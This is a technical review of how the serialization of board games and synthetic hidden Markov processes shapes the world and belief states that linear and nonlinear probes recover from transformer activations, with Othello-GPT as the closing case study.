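# How Writing a Structured World as Tokens Shapes What Sequence Models Represent Linearly

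## How a world is written as tokens and read back with probes

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. These sequences often describe things that are not sequences. A chessboard has two dimensions, a city is a network of streets, and a running program holds several variables at once. Before a model can train on any of them, someone has to choose a serialization, a rule that turns the structured world and its changes into a string of tokens. Researchers then search the trained model for the world state, the facts about the world at one moment, such as what stands on each square of a board. They usually use a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a property of the world from the model's internal activations.

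Whether a probe can recover the world state can depend on the kind of probe. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that a nonlinear probe could read the board from the model's activations, but a linear probe, which takes only a weighted sum of the activations, did poorly.

### One small board, three strings

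An example game uses a board of four squares, with a1 and b1 in the bottom row and a2 and b2 in the top row. Black and White take turns placing a disc on an empty square, and Black goes first. Black plays a1, then White plays b2. Here are three ways to write down the result.

| Serialization | String | Explicit in the string | Needs computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move list | `a1 b2` | squares played, in order | owner of each disc, empty squares, whose turn it is |
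| Cell list | `a1=black b1=empty a2=empty b2=white` | contents of every square | whose turn it is |
| Character string | `X..O` | two discs and two gaps | which square each symbol belongs to, whose turn it is |

The move list doesn't name colours, so a reader has to infer them from each token's position. Odd-numbered tokens are Black's moves and even-numbered tokens are White's. The string `b2 a1` contains the same tokens as `a1 b2` but reverses who owns each square, so a model that only tallied tokens could identify which squares are full but not who owns them. The cell list gives the colour of a1 directly. The character string also shows the colours, but a symbol's square depends on its place in the string. Neither the cell list nor the character string records the order of moves. A reader can still work out the order when each player has one disc, but not once the board is full.

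What a model needs to track depends on the rules as well as the notation. On this board every empty square is a legal move, regardless of who owns the other discs, so a model that predicts random legal moves gains nothing by tracking colour. In Othello a move must trap enemy discs, so the legal moves depend on who owns each disc. Belief-state theory turns this observation into a prediction about activations. A belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states of the data's source, given the tokens so far.

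### Vocabulary, order and what stays implicit

Comparisons between serializations easily mix up several choices that can vary separately. One is the vocabulary, which determines which distinctions get their own token. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) uses 77 token types, 64 of them for squares, so the move f1b5 takes two tokens. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) fuses each Sudoku cell and digit into a single token, which requires 729 token types. Fused tokens don't show that a 5 in one cell and a 5 in its neighbour share a digit, so the model has to learn this from how the tokens are used. Splitting the tokens makes the shared part visible, but the model must then join the pieces across positions.

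The order of tokens can change while the vocabulary stays fixed. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) reports that transformers performed poorly when they received Sudoku cells in a fixed or random order, which led to training on cells in the order a solver would fill them. *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025) describes a task that is almost unlearnable in a random order but has a success rate of nearly 100% in the best one. These results concern correct output, but they matter for probing because a probe is less likely to find a world state in a model that has not learned its world.

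A string can also leave more or less of the world implicit. Toshniwal and colleagues tested this, changing little else, by adding a letter for the moving piece before some of the moves in their training games and leaving the letters out at test time. With 15,000 training games, the letters raised the share of legal predictions for a piece's destination from 74.0% to 88.4%. With 200,000 games, the figures were 97.7% without the letters and 97.0% with them. The annotation therefore made up for scarce data but was unnecessary with enough games. Even a full record of piece placement would omit part of the chess state. Whether a king may still castle, for instance, depends on whether it has moved. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) builds this into its benchmark by giving the model every move and requiring it to compute the state from that history.

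### Inside the transformer

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, begins by looking up a vector for each token. It keeps one such vector at every token position, and each layer adds its output to it. This running vector is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

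$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention term brings in information from other positions. The MLP, a small neural network, applies a nonlinear transformation to each position separately. Models of this kind mask later tokens, so the vector at a token can depend only on that token and those before it.

Training adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The model is never shown a board, but Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that something like a board may form anyway because training rewards the model for telling two contexts apart when doing so improves the prediction.

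Each token has its own vector, so an experimenter must also choose a read position, the token at which to take activations for probing. The serialization determines which positions exist and which tokens the model has processed by each one. In the cell list above, the white disc on b2 is in the last entry, so a probe at any earlier position could not detect it, even in a perfect model. Kniazev and Fijalkow read at a marker token between the last Sudoku clue and the model's first placement. Even a well-chosen position can miss information. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) explains that attention can recover information many layers after the model wrote it at another position. A model might therefore store a disc's colour at the token where the disc appeared and retrieve it only when a prediction needs it, and a probe at the final token would miss it.

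### Linear and nonlinear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for image networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. The network's weights stay fixed. For an activation vector $h$, the probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where training on labelled examples sets only $W$ and $b$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a continuous quantity such as latitude, the same formula without the softmax is a linear regression. Two classes are linearly separable if some $w$ and $b$ make $w \cdot h + b$ positive for every example of one class and negative for every example of the other. Geometrically, a flat surface divides them.

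A nonlinear probe puts at least one hidden layer in between. Li and colleagues used

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h)),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer lets the probe combine directions in ways that no weighted sum can.

The gap between the two probes reflects the format of information more than its presence. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file in hexadecimal code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. Similarly, later layers of a network cannot add information about the input, yet in their experiments the classes became easier to separate linearly with depth. In a board game, the move list completely determines the board, so the full set of token vectors already contains that information before the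 first layer runs. A linear probe tests whether the model has computed the board from the moves and represented it in a form that a linear function can read.

Whether a linear probe succeeds also depends on the experimenter's labels. Suppose the model stores two numbers, $m$ and $t$, along two directions of its residual stream. Let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc on a1 belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be $+1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. A linear probe for "mine or yours" can read $m$ directly and make no mistakes. If the same activations are labeled "black or white" instead, the disc is black exactly when $m$ and $t$ have the same sign, so the black cases lie at two opposite corners of a square and the white cases at the other two. No straight line separates them, and the best line classifies three of the four corners correctly.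 A nonlinear probe with two hidden units can separate them, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(m+t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m-t)$ equals 2 for black and 0 for white.

Relative coding labels each square of an Othello board as mine, yours or empty from the view of the player to move. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Othello model on which linear probes reach 62–75% accuracy for colours and 99% for relative labels. A linear probe may therefore fail because the model lacks the property, or only because the experimenter chose the wrong labels for it.

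### Safeguards

A successful probe can also mislead. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed the method's weaknesses, and researchers now have several checks. The most basic is to score the probe on data it did not train on, because a probe with many weights can memorise its examples. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained theirs on 5,120 puzzles and tested on 1,280 others. Li and colleagues randomly split pairs of activations and square labels, using 80% for training and 20% for validation. This separates the data less well if positions from one game land in both sets, since neighbouring positions share most of their discs. The score should also be compared with a simple baseline, because early in a game a probe that always answers "empty" is usually right.

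Another check is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. Alain and Bengio found that random, untrained layers cut the error of a linear digit classifier from 8% to 2%, so a probe can score well even when the network has learned nothing. This risk is greatest for properties that are simple functions of the tokens. Li and colleagues note that whether an Othello square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, so they trained their probes to distinguish black, white and empty squares.

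Another worry about nonlinear probes is that the probe itself does the computing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task that gives every word type a random but fixed label, which a probe can only memorise. They defined "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points but lowered selectivity by more than 20. By this standard, reading a board with a nonlinear probe is weaker evidence than reading it with a linear one, though a comparison with an untrained network can partly make up for this.

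Control tasks also assume that activations contain no information about the random labels, but a probe can recover a word's random label from activations that preserve the word's identity. This happened in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where a probing method that had appeared selective in other tests scored 74.48% on random labels. For serialized worlds, position in the string is a more pressing confound, because a late token in a game nearly always corresponds to a crowded board. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a control that addresses this problem, though it was developed for written-out reasoning. It shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position, so knowing the position doesn't help a probe beat the control. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on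 a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

None of these checks shows that the model uses what the probe reads. For that, researchers intervene: they change the activations and watch the output. If $w$ is the direction of a linear probe, then

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

removes whatever lies along it. Alternatively, an experimenter can copy the component along $w$ from another input, a technique known as activation patching. A nonlinear probe has no single direction, so Li and colleagues moved the activation step by step along the gradient of the probe's error until the probe reported a different board. On the four-square board, shifting the activations from "a2 is empty" to "a2 is full" should lower the predicted probability of a move to a2 and leave b1 alone.

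Barez and colleagues warn that if erasing a direction changes nothing, the model may still hold the same information elsewhere. Positive results can also mislead when an edit disturbs other properties, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that feature directions are rarely perfectly orthogonal.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind the preference for linear probes stands a conjecture about how networks store things. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature (any property of the input that the network tracks) corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

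$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its strength on input $x$. The choice of features matters for a structured world because a sum of separate vectors for "a1", "b2", "black" and "white" is the same when the two discs trade places. To distinguish the two boards, the model needs directions for combinations, such as "black on a1". Partly for this reason, *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) treats the representation of structured data as an open empirical question.

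Lewis Smith's 2024 essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, from a strong version, that all of them are. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative. Counterexamples to the strong version have since accumulated. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that some features need several dimensions, and its best-known example is the days of the week, which lie on a circle. A linear probe may still work on such a feature. A straight line can separate each of the seven points on the circle from the other six, so a linear classifier could identify the day.

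Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that the hypothesis usually combines. Linear representation means that the network adds features together as vectors. Linear accessibility is a stricter condition, which requires that a linear probe can recover each feature. If at most $k$ of $m$ possible features are active at once, on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough for nonlinear decoding. Linear decoding requires at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ dimensions, which grows almost with the square of $k$. A model with too few dimensions for linear decoding could therefore store features as a sum that only a nonlinear probe can separate. A shortage of dimensions is an unlikely explanation for Othello, however, because 64 squares with three possible contents need at most 192 directions, and the residual stream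 of Li and colleagues' model has 512 dimensions.

Lee and colleagues object that the weak reading is almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can always reply that a nonlinear feature was not one of the "some". They propose making a separate claim for each combination of model, location in the model, feature and dataset. A feature is linearly represented in that setting if some linear map predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. Whether the model uses the feature is a separate claim, which requires an intervention to test. Serialization affects nearly every item on their list, though it is not listed itself, because it determines the strings the model trains on, the token positions available to the probe and the inputs in the test data. Two experiments on the same game with the same labels may therefore test different hypotheses if one writes the game as moves and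 the other as boards.

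## Belief-state theory and its tests on synthetic processes

Belief-state theory predicts that a trained model's activations will have the same geometry as the information an ideal predictor would have to track, which researchers derive from the process that generates the training data. Most probing studies instead start with a property that the experimenter finds natural, such as the colour of a disc, and look for it in the activations. The theory grew out of computational mechanics, a formalism that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction. So far, researchers have mostly tested it on artificial sources small enough that they can calculate the ideal predictor exactly.

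### Hidden states and belief updates

A hidden Markov model is a source with a fixed set of hidden states. At each step it moves to a state, possibly the same one, and emits a token, and an observer sees only the token. For each token $x$ there is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the probability that a source in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$:

$$T^{(x)}_{ij} = \Pr(x, s_j \mid s_i).$$

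An observer who knows these matrices holds a belief $\eta$, a row vector with one probability for each hidden state. After token $x$, Bayes' rule changes the belief to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, first applied this theory to transformers. One of their sources, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. With their settings, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The state it lands in emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075. The matrix for token A is therefore a product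 of two simpler ones:

$$T^{(A)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.075 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.075 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first holds the probabilities of moving between states, and the second holds each state's probability of emitting A.

Before any token arrives, the belief is one third for each state. If the first token is A, the numerator is (0.283, 0.025, 0.025), and dividing by its sum, 0.333, gives the new belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B comes next, the same calculation with $T^{(B)}$ gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The observer now favours the second state, but still considers the first more likely than the third because of the earlier A.

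### From histories to a geometry

A belief state depends on which hidden Markov model describes the source, and infinitely many models can generate the same strings. Predictive states remove this dependence. In the definition that *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) gives, two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same predictive state exactly when

$$\Pr(\text{future} \mid h) = \Pr(\text{future} \mid h')$$

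for every possible future, however long. Two histories that lead to the same belief always share a predictive state, and for a minimal description of the source the converse holds too. Predictive states are the least an observer can remember without predicting worse. They can still far outnumber the hidden states: Mess3 has three hidden states but infinitely many distinct beliefs.

Because the three probabilities sum to 1, every Mess3 belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and at the centre all three states are equally likely. With $n$ hidden states, beliefs lie in a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in $n-1$ dimensions. Each token maps the triangle into a smaller one inside it. For instance, an observer who was certain of the second state would move to (0.374, 0.593, 0.033) after an A. The next token shrinks the result again, so the beliefs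 an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Nearby points in the fractal give similar probabilities for future tokens.

The way a process is written as tokens determines its token matrices. Suppose someone writes Mess3 with a single token for both B and C. The hidden states behave as before, but the matrix for the merged token is $T^{(B)} + T^{(C)}$, which is unchanged if the second and third states are swapped. An observer who starts with equal belief in those two states will always hold equal belief in them, so the triangle of belief states collapses to a line segment. Even in a perfect model, a linear or nonlinear probe trying to tell the second state from the third would score at chance. Shai and colleagues note more generally that what a model learns depends on the tokenization, and only indirectly on the formal structure behind it.

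### Mess3 and RRXOR

To test the prediction, Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on Mess3 strings. They calculated the correct belief for every possible input and fitted a linear regression from activations to beliefs. In the final layer, the regression recovered the triangle and the fractal inside it. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also reproduced the pattern on the remaining 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the predicted points collapsed to the centre, so the regression could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

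Mess3 is an easy case, however, because its next-token probabilities already determine the belief. From the matrix above, the probability that the next token is A is $0.114 + 0.659\,\eta_1$, and the same formula holds for the other two tokens and states. Any good model must therefore have this information near its output. Finding the belief there is evidence about how the model encodes it, since the output layer works with the logarithms of these probabilities, but it doesn't show that the model tracks anything beyond the next token.

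Their other main source, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), separates the two. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. Its five hidden states are the start of a triple, the states after a first 0 and after a first 1, and two states in which the next bit is certain. An observer who doesn't know where the triples begin can pass through 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. For example, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in each of the first three hidden states, but the states differ in what may follow it.

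In the model trained on RRXOR, the regression failed at every single layer, including the final one. It succeeded only when the researchers concatenated the activations from all layers. Pairwise distances between the recovered beliefs matched those between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. Once a regression has recovered the beliefs, the low figure follows from RRXOR itself, where beliefs and next-token probabilities are only loosely related. The main evidence is therefore that the regression succeeded at all. Concatenating layers gives the regression more inputs, which makes a good fit easier, but its error also fell as the model's predictions improved during training, which suggests that the model had learned the beliefs.

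The need to concatenate layers makes the theory harder to refute. Shai and colleagues explain that distinctions with no effect on the next token can disappear before the output, so the final layer need not contain the whole belief. This explains why the probe fails at the final layer, but not why it also fails at every earlier one. Most probes read one layer at a time, and a failure at one layer is weak evidence against the theory if a belief may sit in any layer or be spread across several.

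A transformer can also predict perfectly without representing the belief geometry linearly. Shai and colleagues cite an example that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves RRXOR. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, proved that a model can predict every next token perfectly even though the vector entering its output layer is not a belief state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, attribute this to attention, which lets a transformer look up past tokens when it needs them instead of summarising its history at every step.

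For example, suppose a source emits a random bit, then two filler tokens, then the first bit again. The belief state at the first filler token includes the bit, but a transformer could leave the bit at the first token until it has to predict the repeat. Even a probe on all the layers at the filler token would then fail to find the bit. Training often produces linear belief geometry but need not, so experiments are needed to establish when it does. Hu et al. and Teoh et al. both propose additional training objectives that would force an ideal model to form a belief state at each position.

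### How attention builds a belief

Simplex, the research group behind much of this work, points to a tension between Bayesian updating and the transformer. Each new belief depends on the previous one, but attention processes all the earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers get around this on Mess3. An attention head adds up vectors from earlier positions, and in the first layer each vector can depend only on the token at its own position. The researchers proposed that attention computes a constrained belief:

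$$\bar{\eta}_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \bigl[\Pr(S_d \mid x_s) - \pi\bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any token, $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$, and each bracket is the correction that token $x_s$ would justify if it were the only token. For the string A B from the earlier example, the formula gives (0.514, 0.630, −0.145), while the correct belief is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). A further step is necessary because corrections that are right individually can overshoot when a model adds them, as the negative entry shows.

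After attention but before the MLP, the activations formed a fractal close to the one the constrained formula predicts. The MLP then warped it into the true belief geometry. The match to the formula was close when a state emitted its own letter with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and looser outside that range. A linear probe for the true belief should therefore do worse before the MLP than after it, even for the same model and token.

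The formula also predicts the attention weights. If $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states, a token's correction is multiplied by $1-3x$ with every step into the past. In a model trained with $x = 0.15$, the weights were indeed multiplied by about 0.55 per step. When $x$ exceeds one third, the factor is negative, so the corrections alternate in sign. A single head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative. In this case, models with one head learned a distorted geometry, while models with two heads recovered the right one.

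This mechanism doesn't work for RRXOR. A belief based on any single bit alone returns exactly to its starting value one step later, so the corrections from earlier tokens are all zero. A model must combine bits to get any information from them about the current state. This may be one reason the RRXOR beliefs were spread across layers, though the experiments don't establish it.

### Worlds made of parts

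A source with more hidden states needs a larger simplex. Five independent parts with three states each have $3^5 = 243$ joint states, and the belief simplex of any realistic board game would have more dimensions than the residual stream. A model of such a world has to compress its beliefs. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, compared two hypotheses about how. Under the joint hypothesis, the model tracks the probability of every combination of states. Under the factored hypothesis, it tracks a separate belief for each part and keeps each belief in its own subspace, at right angles to the others. If part $n$ has a $d_n$-dimensional latent state, then

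$$\text{joint: } \prod_n d_n - 1 \text{ dimensions}, \qquad \text{factored: } \sum_n (d_n - 1) \text{ dimensions}.$$

A linear probe can recover the probabilities for each part from either a joint or a factored representation, but it can recover some relations between parts only from the joint one. Take two independent parts with two states each, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that each part is in its first state. A joint representation stores $pq$, $p(1-q)$, $(1-p)q$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$, while a factored one stores only $p$ and $q$. The probe can recover $p$ from either, since the first two joint entries add up to $p$. It can recover $pq$, the probability that both parts are in their first state, only from the joint representation, because no weighted sum of $p$ and $q$ reproduces it.

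Factoring loses no information if two conditions hold. The initial belief must be a product of separate beliefs about the parts, and the matrix for each token must be a tensor product of one matrix per part:

$$T^{(x)} = T^{(x)}_1 \otimes T^{(x)}_2 \otimes \cdots \otimes T^{(x)}_N.$$

In that case $(\eta_1 \otimes \eta_2)(T_1 \otimes T_2) = \eta_1 T_1 \otimes \eta_2 T_2$, so each belief can update on its own. The parts may still influence one another, as long as the token reveals any information that passes between them.

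Whether a world meets the second condition depends on how it is written as tokens. Suppose it has two independent random bits. If the token gives both bits, a model can store them separately without losing information. If the token reveals only whether they match, then after "match" the belief assigns probability 1/2 each to 00 and 11. Each bit alone is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a factored representation would not change, and the model would lose the information that the bits match.

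Shai and colleagues ran five sources side by side, three versions of Mess3 with three possible outputs each and two versions of Bloch Walk with four each. Bloch Walk's latent state resembles that of a quantum bit, and *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) had already shown that networks trained on such sources represent this state better than they represent classical approximations of it. At every step, the researchers combined the five outputs into one arbitrary integer. This produced $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ tokens, plus one to mark the start of a sequence, and nothing in the vocabulary indicated that a token had parts.

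The joint hypothesis predicts 242 dimensions and the factored one predicts 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas an ideal joint representation would need 135. Linear regressions recovered the belief geometry of all five parts. The main model's residual stream has only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but models with 480 gave similar results. To check the angles between subspaces, the researchers varied one part at a time while holding the others fixed. The five sets of activations needed a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so the subspaces were close to orthogonal but overlapped slightly.

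The factoring was already present in the token embedding, the table that maps each token to a vector before the model's first layer. The embedding used about 12 dimensions, the number needed to represent the outputs separately, with two for each three-way output and three for each four-way output. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) likewise found that token embeddings reflected the variables and values of the source. A model can therefore still learn what its tokens have in common when the vocabulary is fused, as with the combined cell-and-digit tokens used for Sudoku.

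Part of the result has a simpler explanation. When the parts are independent, the probability of a fused token is a product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. The output layer computes such logarithms from a weighted sum, and this alone favours a low-dimensional, additive format near the end of the network. As in Mess3, each part's belief also corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of its next output, so the experiment shows how models arrange this information but not whether they would also factor beliefs that matter only for outputs further ahead. The researchers did find factoring in a chain of sources where each part's behaviour depended on the outputs of the parts before it.

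Shai and colleagues then broke the condition for lossless factoring by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so a surprising output from one part makes the outputs of the others less trustworthy, and the beliefs become correlated. At every noise level they tried, the models' activations first settled into roughly 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. The activations stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the information lost in factoring. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias toward factoring. It could also reflect a more general tendency to learn a few useful dimensions first, since even in the noiseless experiment the activations briefly occupied fewer dimensions than the factored representation needs.

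Evidence from pretrained language models is less clear-cut. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) reports that separate variables combine additively, but in subspaces that are not orthogonal and share information. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that models' joint representation of the mean and spread of a stream of numbers was not a simple sum of one curve for the mean and one for the spread.

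### Looking for beliefs in natural text

Ordinary text comes without a known hidden Markov model, so researchers can't calculate the correct beliefs. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore added a hidden state to the text. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The hidden state was the active direction, which stayed the same with probability 0.95 at each token and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. A linear probe on a new transformer trained only on these documents recovered the ideal observer's belief with an $R^2$ of 0.49.

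A control model was trained on text in which the eight directions were equally common but could follow one another in any order. The same probe reached 0.41 on this model, so most of the score reflects evidence in the recent text about which direction is active. Only the remaining 0.08 seems to come from knowing the ring order, and it disappeared before the first switch, where that knowledge doesn't help. Jerpelea also tested how the model arranged the eight states themselves, as distinct from how it represented uncertainty about them. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted the average activations best.

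Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B for beliefs that no one had planted in it. The search used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Levinson grouped features that point into the same small subspace and looked for groups whose activity filled a simplex with at least three corners. Levinson found 13 candidates and built three comparison groups from random features.

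A simplex shape alone is weak evidence, because a few features that each cover a different kind of context can produce one. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group did. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior. Levinson reports that none of the three random groups did, although one caption in the paper contradicts this. Three random groups are too few to settle the matter, because if all 16 groups had been equally likely to pass, those three would still all have failed about 29% of the time. The random groups were also larger on average, which gave them more chances to contain a single feature that predicted better than position did.

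Only one candidate both passed this test and responded well to intervention. Its corners seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person text, and pushing activations towards a corner produced the matching kind of text with a score of 0.419, compared with 0.150 to 0.358 for the random groups. But the candidate passed the test only near its corners. In the interior, where positions would represent uncertain beliefs, position predicted worse than a single feature. Levinson treats the results as preliminary and does not claim to have confirmed that Gemma tracks probabilities over hidden states. Confirming this would require text whose hidden state is known at each token. Board games, the next test of the theory, provide such text.

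## Othello: a move list that never names a colour

The moves in a game of Othello completely determine the board. Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each move must trap a straight, unbroken line of one or more enemy discs between the new disc and another disc of the same player, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't trap anything misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

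Li and colleagues wrote each game as the list of squares played. Their vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are full from the start. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. Black begins on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. In the string `C5 C4`, Black's move to C5 traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black, and White's reply on C4 traps the black disc on D4 and turns it white. Neither D5 nor D4 appears in the string, and neither does any colour. Black can now play B3, C3, D3, E3 or F3, but a model can work this out only from the colours of the discs.

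Li and colleagues' main model, Othello-GPT, is an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data.

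### Colour labels and relative labels

Li and colleagues first labelled each square black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer of the trained model, not much better than their lowest error of 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7% at the seventh layer, against 26.2% at the same layer of the untrained network, so their accuracy depended on something the model had learned in training. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's board representation was nonlinear "in an essential way".

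About 53% of the squares in the data were empty. A probe that always recognised empty squares but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on half of the remaining 47%, or about 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes on the trained model had error rates between 20.4% and 23.1%, which suggests they detected little more than which squares were occupied.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but labelled each square as mine, yours or empty. With these relative labels, linear probes worked almost perfectly. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe classified correctly. The colour columns convert Li and colleagues' error rates into accuracies, and the last column comes from Nanda and colleagues.

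| After layer | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 97.2 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 99.0 |
| 6 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 99.4 |
| 7 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| 8 | 76.9 | 95.4 | 99.5 |

With relative labels, the linear probe beats the nonlinear colour probe at every layer, even though linear probes are weaker. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and matched these relative-label accuracies to within 0.1 points at every layer, while their linear probes for colour stayed between 74.9% and 75.8%.

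Nanda and colleagues report a baseline of 34–37% for an untrained network. A probe could score higher by always answering "empty", so this baseline tells us little about how much of the relative board a probe could recover from a random network. Their interventions, described below, are better evidence that the model represents this board.

### Why colour is a product

As in the earlier example, let $m$ be $+1$ for mine and $-1$ for yours, and let $p$ (earlier $t$) be $+1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. A disc's colour, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is then the product $c = m \cdot p$:

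| To move | Disc | $m$ | $p$ | $c = m \cdot p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ (black) |
| Black | yours | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ (white) |
| White | mine | $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ (white) |
| White | yours | $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ (black) |

A few lines of algebra show that no weighted sum can sort these four cases. Suppose a linear probe computes $am + bp + d$ and answers "black" when the result is positive. The two black rows require

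$$a + b + d > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + d > 0,$$

and adding them gives $2d > 0$. The two white rows require

$$-a + b + d < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad a - b + d < 0,$$

and adding them gives $2d < 0$. Both can't be true. This is the same exclusive-or (XOR) pattern as in RRXOR: neither $m$ nor $p$ alone gives any information about the colour.

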